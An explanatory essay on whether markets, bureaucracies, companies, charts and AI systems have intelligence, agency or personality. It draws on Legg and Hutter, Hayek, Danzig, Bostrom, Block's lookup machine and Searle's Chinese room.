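# Intelligence and agency without personality in markets, tools and AI

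## What intelligence, agency and personality mean

Intelligence is roughly the capacity to solve problems, agency the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, and personality the lasting pattern of temperament and manner by which people recognise an individual. Human beings have all three, but a market, a government department or an AI system can have one without the others. Disputes over whether such systems are intelligent often go wrong because people mean different things by the word. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, observes that computer scientists and philosophers sometimes understand "intelligence" and "agency" in completely different ways.

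### Five examples

A nautical chart does nothing until someone reads it, but it contains the work of surveyors who measured depths and fixed the positions of rocks and lights, and of mathematicians who worked out how to draw a curved sea on flat paper. On the widely used Mercator projection, a straight line marks a course of constant compass bearing, so a navigator with a ruler can find in seconds a course that would otherwise take a page of trigonometry to calculate.

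A wheat market draws on what farmers know about their fields, millers about their orders and shippers about their costs. If drought ruins the harvest in one region, sellers have less grain, buyers bid against each other, and the price goes up. Bakers on another continent then waste less flour and farmers there sow more wheat, though many of them have never heard of the drought. The price is a coarse-graining, a summary that drops nearly all the detail (which farms, which weeks, how dry) and leaves a number people can act on.

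A company keeps knowledge in its employees' heads and in files, procedures and software that stay behind when employees leave. It can build an airliner, which no single person knows how to do. It also owns property, signs contracts and can be sued over them.

A chess engine contains the rules of the game and its programmers' methods for judging a position, and it searches far more continuations than any player could. To build an AI assistant, developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing to predict the next piece of text and then, as Ward explains in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), train it further to act in line with human preferences. They can also connect it to tools such as internet search. According to Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), AI agents can now read instructions, call tools, revise plans and keep going until the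 task is done.

Long before computers existed, philosophers asked whether artificial things could have minds or wills. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, with officials as its joints and equity and laws as its reason and will. Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), described a merchant who seeks only his own gain but is led by an "invisible hand" to promote a public benefit he never intended. People constructed a will for Hobbes's state, whereas the outcome Smith described looks purposeful even though nobody holds the purpose. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, grouped organisations, markets and computer programs together as artificial things in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969 and later editions). He treated an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment, its own makeup, and the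 outer environment in which it has to work. When the two are well matched, an observer can predict much of what the artefact does from its purpose and surroundings, with little knowledge of its insides.

### Intelligence as performance

One way to define intelligence is by results alone. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) began with ten definitions by psychologists and identified three shared features: an individual, surroundings that the individual does not fully know in advance, and success at some goal. They summarized these as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

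To turn this into mathematics, they set an agent and an environment to take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. One of their illustrations is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, winning the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess 1, which succeeds half the time. A player who keeps count, however, can discover that the coins are biased and change the guess. An agent's score across all environments is

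$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, a rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The sign Σ adds up the results over all of them.
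- V is the value that the agent achieves in that environment, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect there.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- 2 to the power of minus K(μ) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Every extra bit of description halves it.

An environment with a 10-bit description thus has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about 1 in a million. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because equal weights cannot be spread over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6,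 8 answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters for markets and companies because the environments in which they have to succeed may not be simple, and the formula gives any one complicated environment very little weight.

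This measure depends heavily on breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns a high reward at chess but does badly everywhere else, so Legg and Hutter rate its universal intelligence as very low. They place it below a crude program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, picks the best-looking action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it. The formula is hard to apply beyond clear cases like these because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

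The measure also requires something that acts and a standard for scoring its actions. A chart takes no actions, so there is nothing to score. Legg and Hutter discuss the similar case of a library and hold that knowledge is not enough for intelligence unless the system can use it effectively. The wheat market is a harder case. Its prices could count as its actions, but the standard might be how steadily people get bread, how much traders earn, or how well today's price predicts next month's. A market could do well on one of these and badly on another.

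In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the environment supplies the reward, though they acknowledge that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system. A high score therefore shows that a system can reach goals defined by someone else, but not whether it has goals of its own. Ward makes the related point that an AI system trained on a reward signal may not adopt that reward as its goal.

### Intelligence as a way of producing performance

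Other philosophers hold that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers. In 1981 Ned Block described an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table and passes the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human. The machine works nothing out, and Block concluded that any intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers. John Searle's "Chinese room" is a similar argument about understanding. Searle imagines himself in a room, following written rules for handling Chinese characters so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands no Chinese.

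Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. A machine that scores highly can solve a huge range of problems, and their aim is to build powerful and flexible machines, so "understanding" is irrelevant to that aim if it has no measurable effect on performance. That is a reasonable answer for an engineer, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whose intelligence is at work in a chart or a market. Block's table is too large ever to exist, so a real system that copes with many new situations must be doing something more efficient than looking up answers. Broad performance is therefore some evidence about the inner process, but it does not show whether the process is of the right kind.

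Both camps can accept that intelligence involves the ability to solve problems or reach goals in varied circumstances, but they disagree about whether it requires anything more.

### Agents, from thermostats to people

Computer science uses a broad definition of an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, quoted in List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), presents AI as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". Roli's lecture slides based on the book, *Intelligent agents*, list thermostats as examples alongside humans and robots. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which is enough to make it an agent in this minimal sense.

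The computer scientist John McCarthy went further and credited thermostats with beliefs that the room is too hot, too cold, or just right. Searle ridiculed the idea in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, but McCarthy's position was more careful than the joke suggests. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy held that talk of a machine's beliefs and wants is sometimes correct "if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what people know about its state. Such talk is easy to check with a thermostat but adds little. It becomes useful with machines whose inner structure nobody fully knows.

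The thick sense of agency, which is common in philosophy, requires beliefs, desires and intentions. List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as rankings of such states. An intention is a lasting commitment to a course of action that limits what the agent later considers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He counts anything that people can usefully and extensively predict this way as an intentional system. List treats success with the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as its definition. The evidence is strongest when the system's behaviour can't be explained without the stance. The evidence is weak for a thermostat, because a description of its sensor and switch explains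 everything it does.

Ward asks instead whether a system adapts its behaviour robustly, across a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. If somebody leaves a window open in January, a thermostat will run the heating all night, whereas a person would shut the window. Ferreira, who works for an AI company and offers a theory without experiments, argues that agency requires at least five elements (perception, intent, a weighing of what matters, constraint and feedback), and a thermostat does not have them all. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) likewise reserves the term for systems that deliberate with the help of a model, though it notes that some approaches in AI count thermostats as agents.

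On the most demanding accounts, it also matters where the goals come from. Spiegel reports that philosophers typically expect an agent to have deliberated about goals that it set for itself, whereas on the technical definition the goals come from outside. *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, a newsletter post by the cognitive scientist luccogzest, distinguishes top-level goals from derived ones. For someone planning a trip to see a loved one, seeing that person is the top-level goal and buying a ticket is a derived goal. Many AI systems can produce derived goals from a task that a user supplies.

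A workable definition between these extremes is that an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue goals, guided by some representation of those goals. A thermostat is a borderline case because its dial setting represents a goal, but it has only one goal, which someone else set.

### Personality, personhood and consciousness

Trait psychologists use "personality" to mean relatively stable differences in how individuals think, feel and behave. Their most widely used scheme, the five-factor model, rates each person on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A single outburst does not make someone neurotic, because a trait has to show over years and in different situations. In everyday use, "personality" also covers a person's values and style, so it means a stable, recognisable pattern of temperament, values and manner that belongs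 to one individual. Such a pattern does not imply any particular level of ability, so a brilliant mathematician may be timid or bold, warm or cold. A persona, by contrast, is a character that a language model portrays in its text, as distinct from the model itself.

Personhood is the legal or moral standing of a person. The law can grant it to things with no temperament, and Ward cites corporations and sovereign states as examples. Ward also mentions that Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a humanoid robot in 2017. Ward proposes three necessary conditions for personhood in the philosophical sense, none of which is a personality trait such as shyness or cheerfulness: agency, the ability to attribute mental states to others, and self-awareness. The self-awareness condition goes back to John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself".

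Consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the creature. Whether agency needs it depends on the theory. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), most theories of belief and desire don't require conscious experience for either, which would allow for an agent that feels nothing. But if desire is based on pleasure, as some theories hold, a system without experiences has no desires. Spiegel doubts that consciousness can mark a sharp boundary between human and artificial intelligence while nobody knows exactly what consciousness is.

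### How the properties come apart

The table applies these definitions to the five examples.

| Example | Performance across varied circumstances | Agent in the thin sense | Beliefs and goals of its own | Personality | Legal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautical chart | None without a reader | No | No | No | No |
| Wheat market | Wide, within one trade | Arguable | Disputed | No | No |
| Company | Wide | Yes | Disputed | Not in the psychologist's sense | Yes |
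| Chess engine | Superb, in one game | Yes | At most the goal of winning | No | No |
| AI assistant | Wide | Yes | Disputed | Portrays a persona; the rest is disputed | No |

A chess engine is very good at one task but has hardly any agency in the thick sense and no temperament. When players call an engine aggressive or patient, they are describing its style of play. Personality is also distinct from legal personhood, which a company has and a dog, despite its temperament, does not. The company has no personality of its own. Its culture may stay cautious or ruthless for decades, but that culture is a pattern in the conduct of many people, each with their own temperament. Philosophers have devised formal tests for the separate question of whether a company has beliefs and goals.

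The AI assistant is the hardest to classify. List's case against its having beliefs is that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or to different wordings of a question. But internal states that represent the world accurately would help a model predict text, so training might produce them as a by-product. List cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that found units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates, and agrees with those who consider the question largely empirical. Ward, reviewing the research up to early 2025, called the evidence on AI personhood "surprisingly inconclusive". AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, but Ferreira maintains that most of them still start work only in response to a request, a schedule or some other outside event.

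The wheat market has no temperament or legal standing, and it probably has no goal. If it is intelligent, that can only be because of how well it adjusts to droughts, wars and new crops, or because of how its traders' separate decisions combine.

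## The case that markets and bureaucracies are intelligent

The best reason for calling a market intelligent is that it can solve a problem that none of its traders understands. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of how this happens in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), written during a long dispute over whether a central planning board could replace markets. Finding the best use of a society's resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind knew every resource, technique and preference, but nobody does. Hayek pointed out that much of this knowledge is about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people who know these things live far apart, and much of what they know would be out of date by the time they reported it to a head office.

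### Hayek's tin market

Hayek supposes that tin becomes scarcer because, somewhere in the world, someone finds a new use for it or a source of supply fails. The few people who know about the change bid for the remaining tin, so the price rises and users elsewhere cut back. Some switch to another metal, which becomes scarcer and more expensive in turn, so its users also look for substitutes. The adjustment spreads to the things people make from tin, to the substitutes for those things, and so on through the economy. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, although nobody ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know the cause.

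Hayek thought it very significant that the cause of a tin shortage makes no difference to what tin users should do. Each trader knows only a small part of the market, but these parts overlap enough for the relevant information to reach everyone.

An example shows why a single price leads to a good result. Suppose one more kilogram of tin is worth 30 dollars to a solder maker and 20 dollars to a cannery. Moving a kilogram from the cannery to the solder maker would create 10 dollars of value. If both face a price of 25 dollars, the cannery buys less and the solder maker buys more until the next kilogram is worth 25 dollars to each, when no further transfer would help. Economists' general condition is that the rate at which one good can replace another at the margin, called the rate of substitution, must be the same in all their uses. A planner who had seen both firms' accounts would order the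 same division of the tin, but the firms arrive at it knowing only their own business and the price.

Hayek also argued that even a mind that knew everything could not rethink the whole economy each time something small changed. It would have to attach a number to each resource, summing up how much depended on it, and work from those numbers. Prices are numbers of this kind, so traders already use the shortcut that an ideal planner would need.

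This is impressive problem-solving, but Hayek himself compared the price system to machinery for registering change and to a telecommunications network. He also conceded that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid. The calculation above is also limited because it measures value by what buyers will pay. A rich buyer acting on a whim can therefore outbid a poor buyer in need, and smoke from a tin smelter doesn't affect the price if nobody has to pay for the damage. Markets are very good at one problem, allocating goods according to what people are able and willing to pay.

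### Danzig on bureaucracies and machines

In his essay, Hayek argued that officials who work from statistics have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, even when the differences matter for the decision. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, views bureaucracies more favorably. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), he treats this loss of detail as the source of their power as well as their faults.

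No official could consider the whole lives of a million people who apply for disability benefits. A form reduces each applicant to a few dozen entries, so clerks in different towns can treat similar cases alike. Danzig remarks that even ardent capitalists would not want a market to decide who qualifies. Markets similarly reduce the world to prices, and computers reduce it to digits and pixels. Much of the detail is lost before it reaches the people in charge. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post about companies as a kind of AI ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"), observes that companies pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly.

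Danzig also holds that all three systems find patterns without understanding causes. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain but does not cause it. Johannes Kepler discovered that the planets move in ellipses but did not know why, and Isaac Newton explained it decades later. According to Danzig, markets, junior officials and machine learning are in Kepler's position. Traders arrive at a price without a shared theory of what drives it, and a clerk applies a rule without asking whether it is wise. Senior officials, however, can add some reasoning about causes.

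The comparison now fits markets better than it fits machines. In January 2022, before AI assistants built on language models came into wide use, Danzig wrote that only humans have insight into causes. The discovery that these models encode places and dates internally makes it harder to dismiss them as mere pattern-matchers. They also work from text, which is a far richer input than a market's prices or a bureaucracy's forms.

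Danzig argues that an individual human mind is the wrong standard for judging artificial intelligence. The US Department of Defense defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence. Danzig objects that this defines one unclear idea in terms of another and draws attention away from markets and bureaucracies, which are not individuals. Many important achievements of human intelligence are also collective. It makes little sense to judge these systems by their resemblance to a single mind, because people rely on them to find patterns in large amounts of data, which a single mind does poorly.

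In place of that standard, Danzig uses "intelligence" for a loose group of things that take in information, process it in ways that are hard to follow, and produce something more valuable. The weakest part of this definition is that the process must be hard to follow. Danzig is right that people tend to dismiss a process they fully understand as "just computation". But an office would not become less capable if an auditor worked out how it reached its decisions, and the weather is hard to follow without being intelligent. Without that requirement, the definition becomes a performance standard much like Legg and Hutter's.

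Danzig draws practical lessons for machines from this history. One is to supervise intelligent machines as organisations supervise clerks, because such machines change with experience and meet situations that no test anticipated. Engineers usually test a machine against a specification, put it into service and afterwards check mainly for wear. A new clerk passes an examination, serves probation, and then gains or loses authority depending on how the work goes.

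Regulation tends to follow failure. Supporters of markets and bureaucracies first presented them as neutral ways to allocate goods and make decisions, and later failures exposed the values built into them. The United States created its Securities and Exchange Commission after the stock market crash of 1929. New rules also followed the crisis of 2008, in which investors had trusted top credit ratings on bonds backed by risky mortgages. Danzig expects a similar sequence with machines, but with much less time to adapt. The mortgage bonds also show why Danzig considers these systems "remarkably smart and remarkably stupid", since traders who rely on a rating will efficiently arrive at the wrong price if the rating is false.

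### Is superintelligence already here?

Some writers go further and say that these systems are already superintelligent. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* quotes Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, as saying in a November 2025 talk that "superintelligence is already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. The talk's abstract, Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025), also includes markets. Weyl repeated the argument at Columbia University in December, urging the audience to accept that "we are the superintelligence", according to Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It’s Social*.

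Weyl considers these systems intelligent because they can do things that human beings cannot do on their own. One of his examples is Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. Managers cannot teach every worker everything about how a car is made, so they pass on the most relevant information about the wider process. Workers can then improve their own step in ways that help the whole line. Weyl also stresses common knowledge, which means that people know something, know that others know it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd can act on it only after a child laughs aloud.

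When asked to define intelligence for technological systems, Weyl gave more weight to whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by an internal logic than to whether it does tasks in a human-like way. A car company with inspectors and auditors fits this description quite well. The price in a wheat market responds to new information, but no part of the price mechanism checks whether the market is working properly, which is usually a regulator's job. Asian Management Insights (2023) offers a more cautious version of the idea, using the word "superminds" for groups, such as companies, governments and labour markets, whose members act together "in ways that seem intelligent".

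A participant in an online forum tried to make the claim about markets measurable by defining a superintelligent system as one more intelligent than unorganised humans, and measuring intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services. The argument concludes that markets are superintelligent because people would produce far less without them. But output also depends on things other than intelligence, such as the weather, oil discoveries and the size of the workforce. Unorganised humans are also a weak comparison, since almost any organisation that keeps people from getting in each other's way would outproduce them.

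### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a much higher bar in *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides superintelligence into three forms. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence could do what a human does, but faster. A quality superintelligence could carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, much as human thought is beyond other animals. *Collective superintelligence*, a short reference entry by Leo and Pablo, gives Bostrom's definition of the collective form as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

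The word "current" settles part of the dispute. Today's companies and markets are themselves current cognitive systems, so they cannot vastly outstrip everything that now exists. Weyl and Bostrom can both be right because they make different comparisons. Weyl compares institutions with individuals, while Bostrom compares future systems with everything people can do now, including what they do together.

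Of speed, collective and quality superintelligence, companies come closest to the collective form. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. Both jobs can be split into pieces small enough for one person. But companies lack speed superintelligence, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack quality superintelligence, because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover Einstein's theory of general relativity.

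Companies are often slower than their own employees. *Superintelligence 5* imagines someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. An employee can step in as quickly as anyone else, but any thinking the company contributed happened months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures and incentives. Stock markets are a partial exception. Danzig reports that machines start about three-quarters of American stock trades, and trading programs can react faster than any person, though that speed comes from the programs.

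Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, argues that SpaceX is superintelligent at rocket design, because it can design a better rocket than any individual engineer could, but only in the sense that a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic. A firm can bring together specialists in engines, aerodynamics and electronics, which gives it a wider range of skills than any person has, but it may be no better than the best specialist within each field. A company that hired the world's best players of a strategy game would not play it better than they do. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team from around the world that had worked out its moves together over the internet.

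Miles also uses a simple model to show why adding people brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a group always picks its best idea. The best of two independent ideas averages about 111, the best of 100 about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165, so the last 900 people add only about 15 points. (The figures Miles reads off a simulation are lower but flatten out in the same way.) Real groups do worse than this, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers do not always recognise the best one. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be crucial, and a company of Go players would almost certainly have rejected it.

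In the model, people start afresh with every problem, which underrates institutions. An ordinary engineer can now solve equations that nobody before Newton could, because schools and textbooks have passed the method on. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists this kind of teaching among the ways groups outperform individuals, since learning a method is usually easier than inventing it. Over centuries, then, institutions can raise the quality of their members' ideas as well as the quantity. At any given time, though, Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* seems about right that companies are superhuman at tasks that divide well among many workers, and that on other tasks they range from below human level to the level of a very able person.

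### A market of cats

A reply to the forum argument about output uses a thought experiment to test how far a market depends on its members. Fifteen housecats live behind walls and trade objects through a chute for treats. By the reply's figures, a cat's brain has about 10 trillion connections between cells and a human brain about 150 trillion, so the fifteen cats together have about as many as one person. Some cats might specialise in hunting and others in exploring, and all might gain. But they would never learn abstract mathematics by trading, because offers and payments carry little information and competitors have reasons to keep what they know to themselves.

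The example shows that trade cannot make up for abilities that the traders lack altogether. A system can still do more than its parts, as a brain can do mathematics although no single brain cell can. But brain cells constantly exchange signals over a dense network, while the cats have only the chute. Human traders have language, contracts and written records, so a human market is somewhere between the cats and a brain. Experiments can measure how much of its success comes from the rules of trading and how much from clever traders.

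### Visible mistakes

Another way to test an institution's intelligence is to ask whether outsiders can spot its mistakes. A commenter on the AI Impacts page points out that a good chess player who sees a modern program make a strange move should assume the move is strong. People don't make the same assumption about companies. Share prices commonly rise after a company dismisses a chief executive, even when many investors had thought for years that the appointment was a mistake. The commenter concludes that companies are not superintelligences.

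Asset markets do better on this test. Few people would believe someone who claimed to have a secret method for predicting 10% moves in large companies' share prices from public information. But markets produce prices, not plans. As the comment notes, nobody knows how to get a reactor design from the market by spending a hundred million dollars on trades. A reply on the same page objects that this kind of efficiency is relative, so a company may perform badly compared with a market and still outdo most individuals. That is a fair defence of calling companies intelligent, though it does not make them superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

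### Calculators and natural selection

A standard that counts only results may classify too many things as intelligent. Calculators divide long numbers better than anyone, and natural selection has produced eyes, wings and immune systems without thought.

The calculator is easier to exclude, because its ability is so narrow. But some people who argue that institutions are intelligent have dropped the requirement of breadth. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, another forum post, reports an objection from the AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser that organisations are less versatile than humans and are not usually the best at tasks such as composing novels. The post's answer is that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count. By that standard a calculator would be highly intelligent, since arithmetic is the only skill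 relevant to its purpose. The case for markets is stronger if it keeps the requirement of breadth and argues that markets meet it to some degree. Markets use the same trading rules to adjust to droughts, wars, new inventions and changes of taste, and to set prices for wheat, labour and paintings.

Natural selection is harder to exclude, because it works in oceans, in deserts and among the bacteria in a hospital ward. One reply is to count it as intelligent, on the grounds that intelligence comes in degrees and in different kinds. Legg and Hutter's measure treats intelligence as a matter of degree. *The other superintelligence* argues that no reasonable definition of an intelligent agent would exclude a human collective. Intelligence and agency are separate questions, however. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay that builds on Danzig's work, denies that AI, markets or states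 want anything.

If intelligence is a matter of degree, it is easy to call something intelligent, so anyone who does has to say what the system can do and how it does it. Natural selection keeps whichever random variations survive and reproduce. It takes generations, and it cannot favour a harmful change now because the change will be useful later. A market can respond within hours, and it can respond to events that have not happened yet, although the foresight comes from the people trading in it. If grain merchants expect a poor harvest next year, they store wheat, which raises the price today and leaves more bread for the year when people will need it.

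## The case that the intelligence belongs to the people behind the technology

When merchants store wheat ahead of a poor harvest, the market benefits from the merchants' foresight. Several philosophers and social scientists similarly credit nearly all the cleverness that people see in charts, markets and computers to the people who made them, filled them with knowledge or take part in them. If they are right, a system can perform extremely well without having any intelligence of its own.

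### Block's list of conversations

The clearest example is the lookup machine in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block wanted to refute the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, so he needed a machine that could do this and was obviously not intelligent.

Block imagines a team of programmers who go through every conversation that people could type in an hour and store in a machine those in which one side's replies all make sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imitate a specific person, perhaps Block's Aunt Bertha. If the judge opens with A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second line, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth line. It continues this way until the hour is up.

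The list would be enormous. Take an exchange of only 1,000 characters, which is less than a page, in an alphabet of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks. There are 100 possibilities for the first character, 100 × 100 for the first two, and so on, so the number of possible strings is

$$100^{1000} = (10^{2})^{1000} = 10^{2000}$$

The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but excluding those would still leave about $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, plausible texts of 1,000 characters, based on a 1951 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English carries roughly one bit of information per character. Block also describes a smaller machine, which stores a tree with only one reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, the tree still needs up to $100^{500} = 10^{1000}$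 branches. For an hour's conversation, Block discusses an estimate of $10^{1500}$ strings, based on 100 sentences with $10^{15}$ meaningful possibilities for each.

Block did not think these numbers weakened his argument, because he was attacking a definition. If something could in principle meet a definition of intelligence without being intelligent, the definition is wrong, even if nobody could ever build it.

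Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and he credits the programmers because they did all the thinking. If the machine makes a clever pun, the pun is on the list because a programmer thought of it as a reply to exactly that conversation, and the rest of the team could say who came up with it. Block compares the machine to a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The player's moves look brilliant because the grandmasters are in effect playing each other.

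A two-way radio also gives sensible replies, because someone at the other end hears the question and answers it. Block's programmers, however, finish their work before the judge types a word. A nautical chart is like Block's machine, since it still shows a rock long after the surveyors have died. A wheat market is more like the radio, because its traders respond to the news. But no trader works out the market price in the way that Jones thinks of the pun, although one can credit the traders as a group.

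Daniel Dennett tried to save the definition that Block attacked by suggesting that an intelligent system must also give its sensible replies without having to search through an exploding number of possibilities. Block answered that adding this condition concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. That argument would save a standard based on performance only if some test of performance could always expose a system that just repeats what other people thought of.

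### Borrowed meaning

John Searle made a related argument about meaning. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. A sailor's belief that a rock lies ahead is about the rock, and so is the cross on the chart. According to Searle, the belief has original intentionality, meaning it is about the rock regardless of how anyone else interprets it. The cross has only derived intentionality, because it is about the rock only as long as surveyors and sailors use it that way. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes original intentionality, in Searle's theory, as a biologically more basic feature of the mind and brain.

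Derived meaning is still real meaning. In a passage that Murphy (2014) quotes, Searle insists that a map can literally be a correct representation of California. He contrasts this with figures of speech, such as saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He thinks people talk this way because their tools are extensions of their own purposes.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, aimed the Chinese room argument at programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out, because the program contains information about what usually happens in restaurants.

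In his thought experiment, Searle is in a room and receives background information, a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He answers by following English rules that go only by the shapes of the characters. He also answers questions about stories in English. To people outside, both sets of answers seem equally good, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. If a computer seems to mean something, he argues, the meaning comes from its programmers and users.

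### Whether the room understands

Defenders of AI often reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, with its rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise all the rules and do the work in his head, outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

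Some defenders then say that Searle contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle comes after which. He adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since someone could describe digestion as a program.

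Searle's answer assumes that if something inside a person understood Chinese, the person would too. This is doubtful, because people judge how far away a ball is by comparing the images from their two eyes, without knowing how they do it. But those who say the system understands also have a problem. Their main reason is that it gives good answers, and Searle's example challenges the inference from good answers to understanding.

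Something like the Chinese room took place in January 1956. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems, but they were still waiting for their computer, so they ran the program on people. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) reprints Simon's account. Simon's wife, some graduate students and his three children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, each took a card that held one part of the program or of its memory, and did their part whenever the program called for it. They proved the theorems, although Simon remarked that they were no more responsible for what they did than the slave boy whom Socrates leads through a geometry problem in Plato's *Meno*. But the cards held rules and axioms for finding proofs, and no finished proofs, whereas Block's programmers write down the answers themselves.

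Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that large language models have fatally undermined Searle's argument. Good performance alone cannot undermine it, because Searle already assumes that the room's answers are perfect. Evidence about a model's internal workings may be more useful. Some language models have units that encode places and dates. Block's list has no counterpart to these units, so they are evidence against likening those models to the list. But Searle could dismiss them as more symbols that mean nothing to the machine, and it is hard to say what finding about a program would change his mind.

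### Language models as social technologies

In March 2025, a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist made a version of this argument about today's AI in *Science*. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual debate over large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They think people should compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

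Print and libraries let people use what others have found out. Markets and bureaucracies also reorganise that knowledge into prices, official categories and statistics such as gross domestic product. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries "lossy" because they are selective and nobody can recover the full detail from them. The loss can be dangerous. Before the 2008 crisis, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

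A language model is a lossy summary of the text it learned to predict. Farrell and colleagues borrow the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of such a model to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by throwing away detail. Like a price, the summary lets people do things they couldn't do with the original mass of information. They can, for instance, turn a plain argument into flowery metaphors or condense ornate prose into a paragraph.

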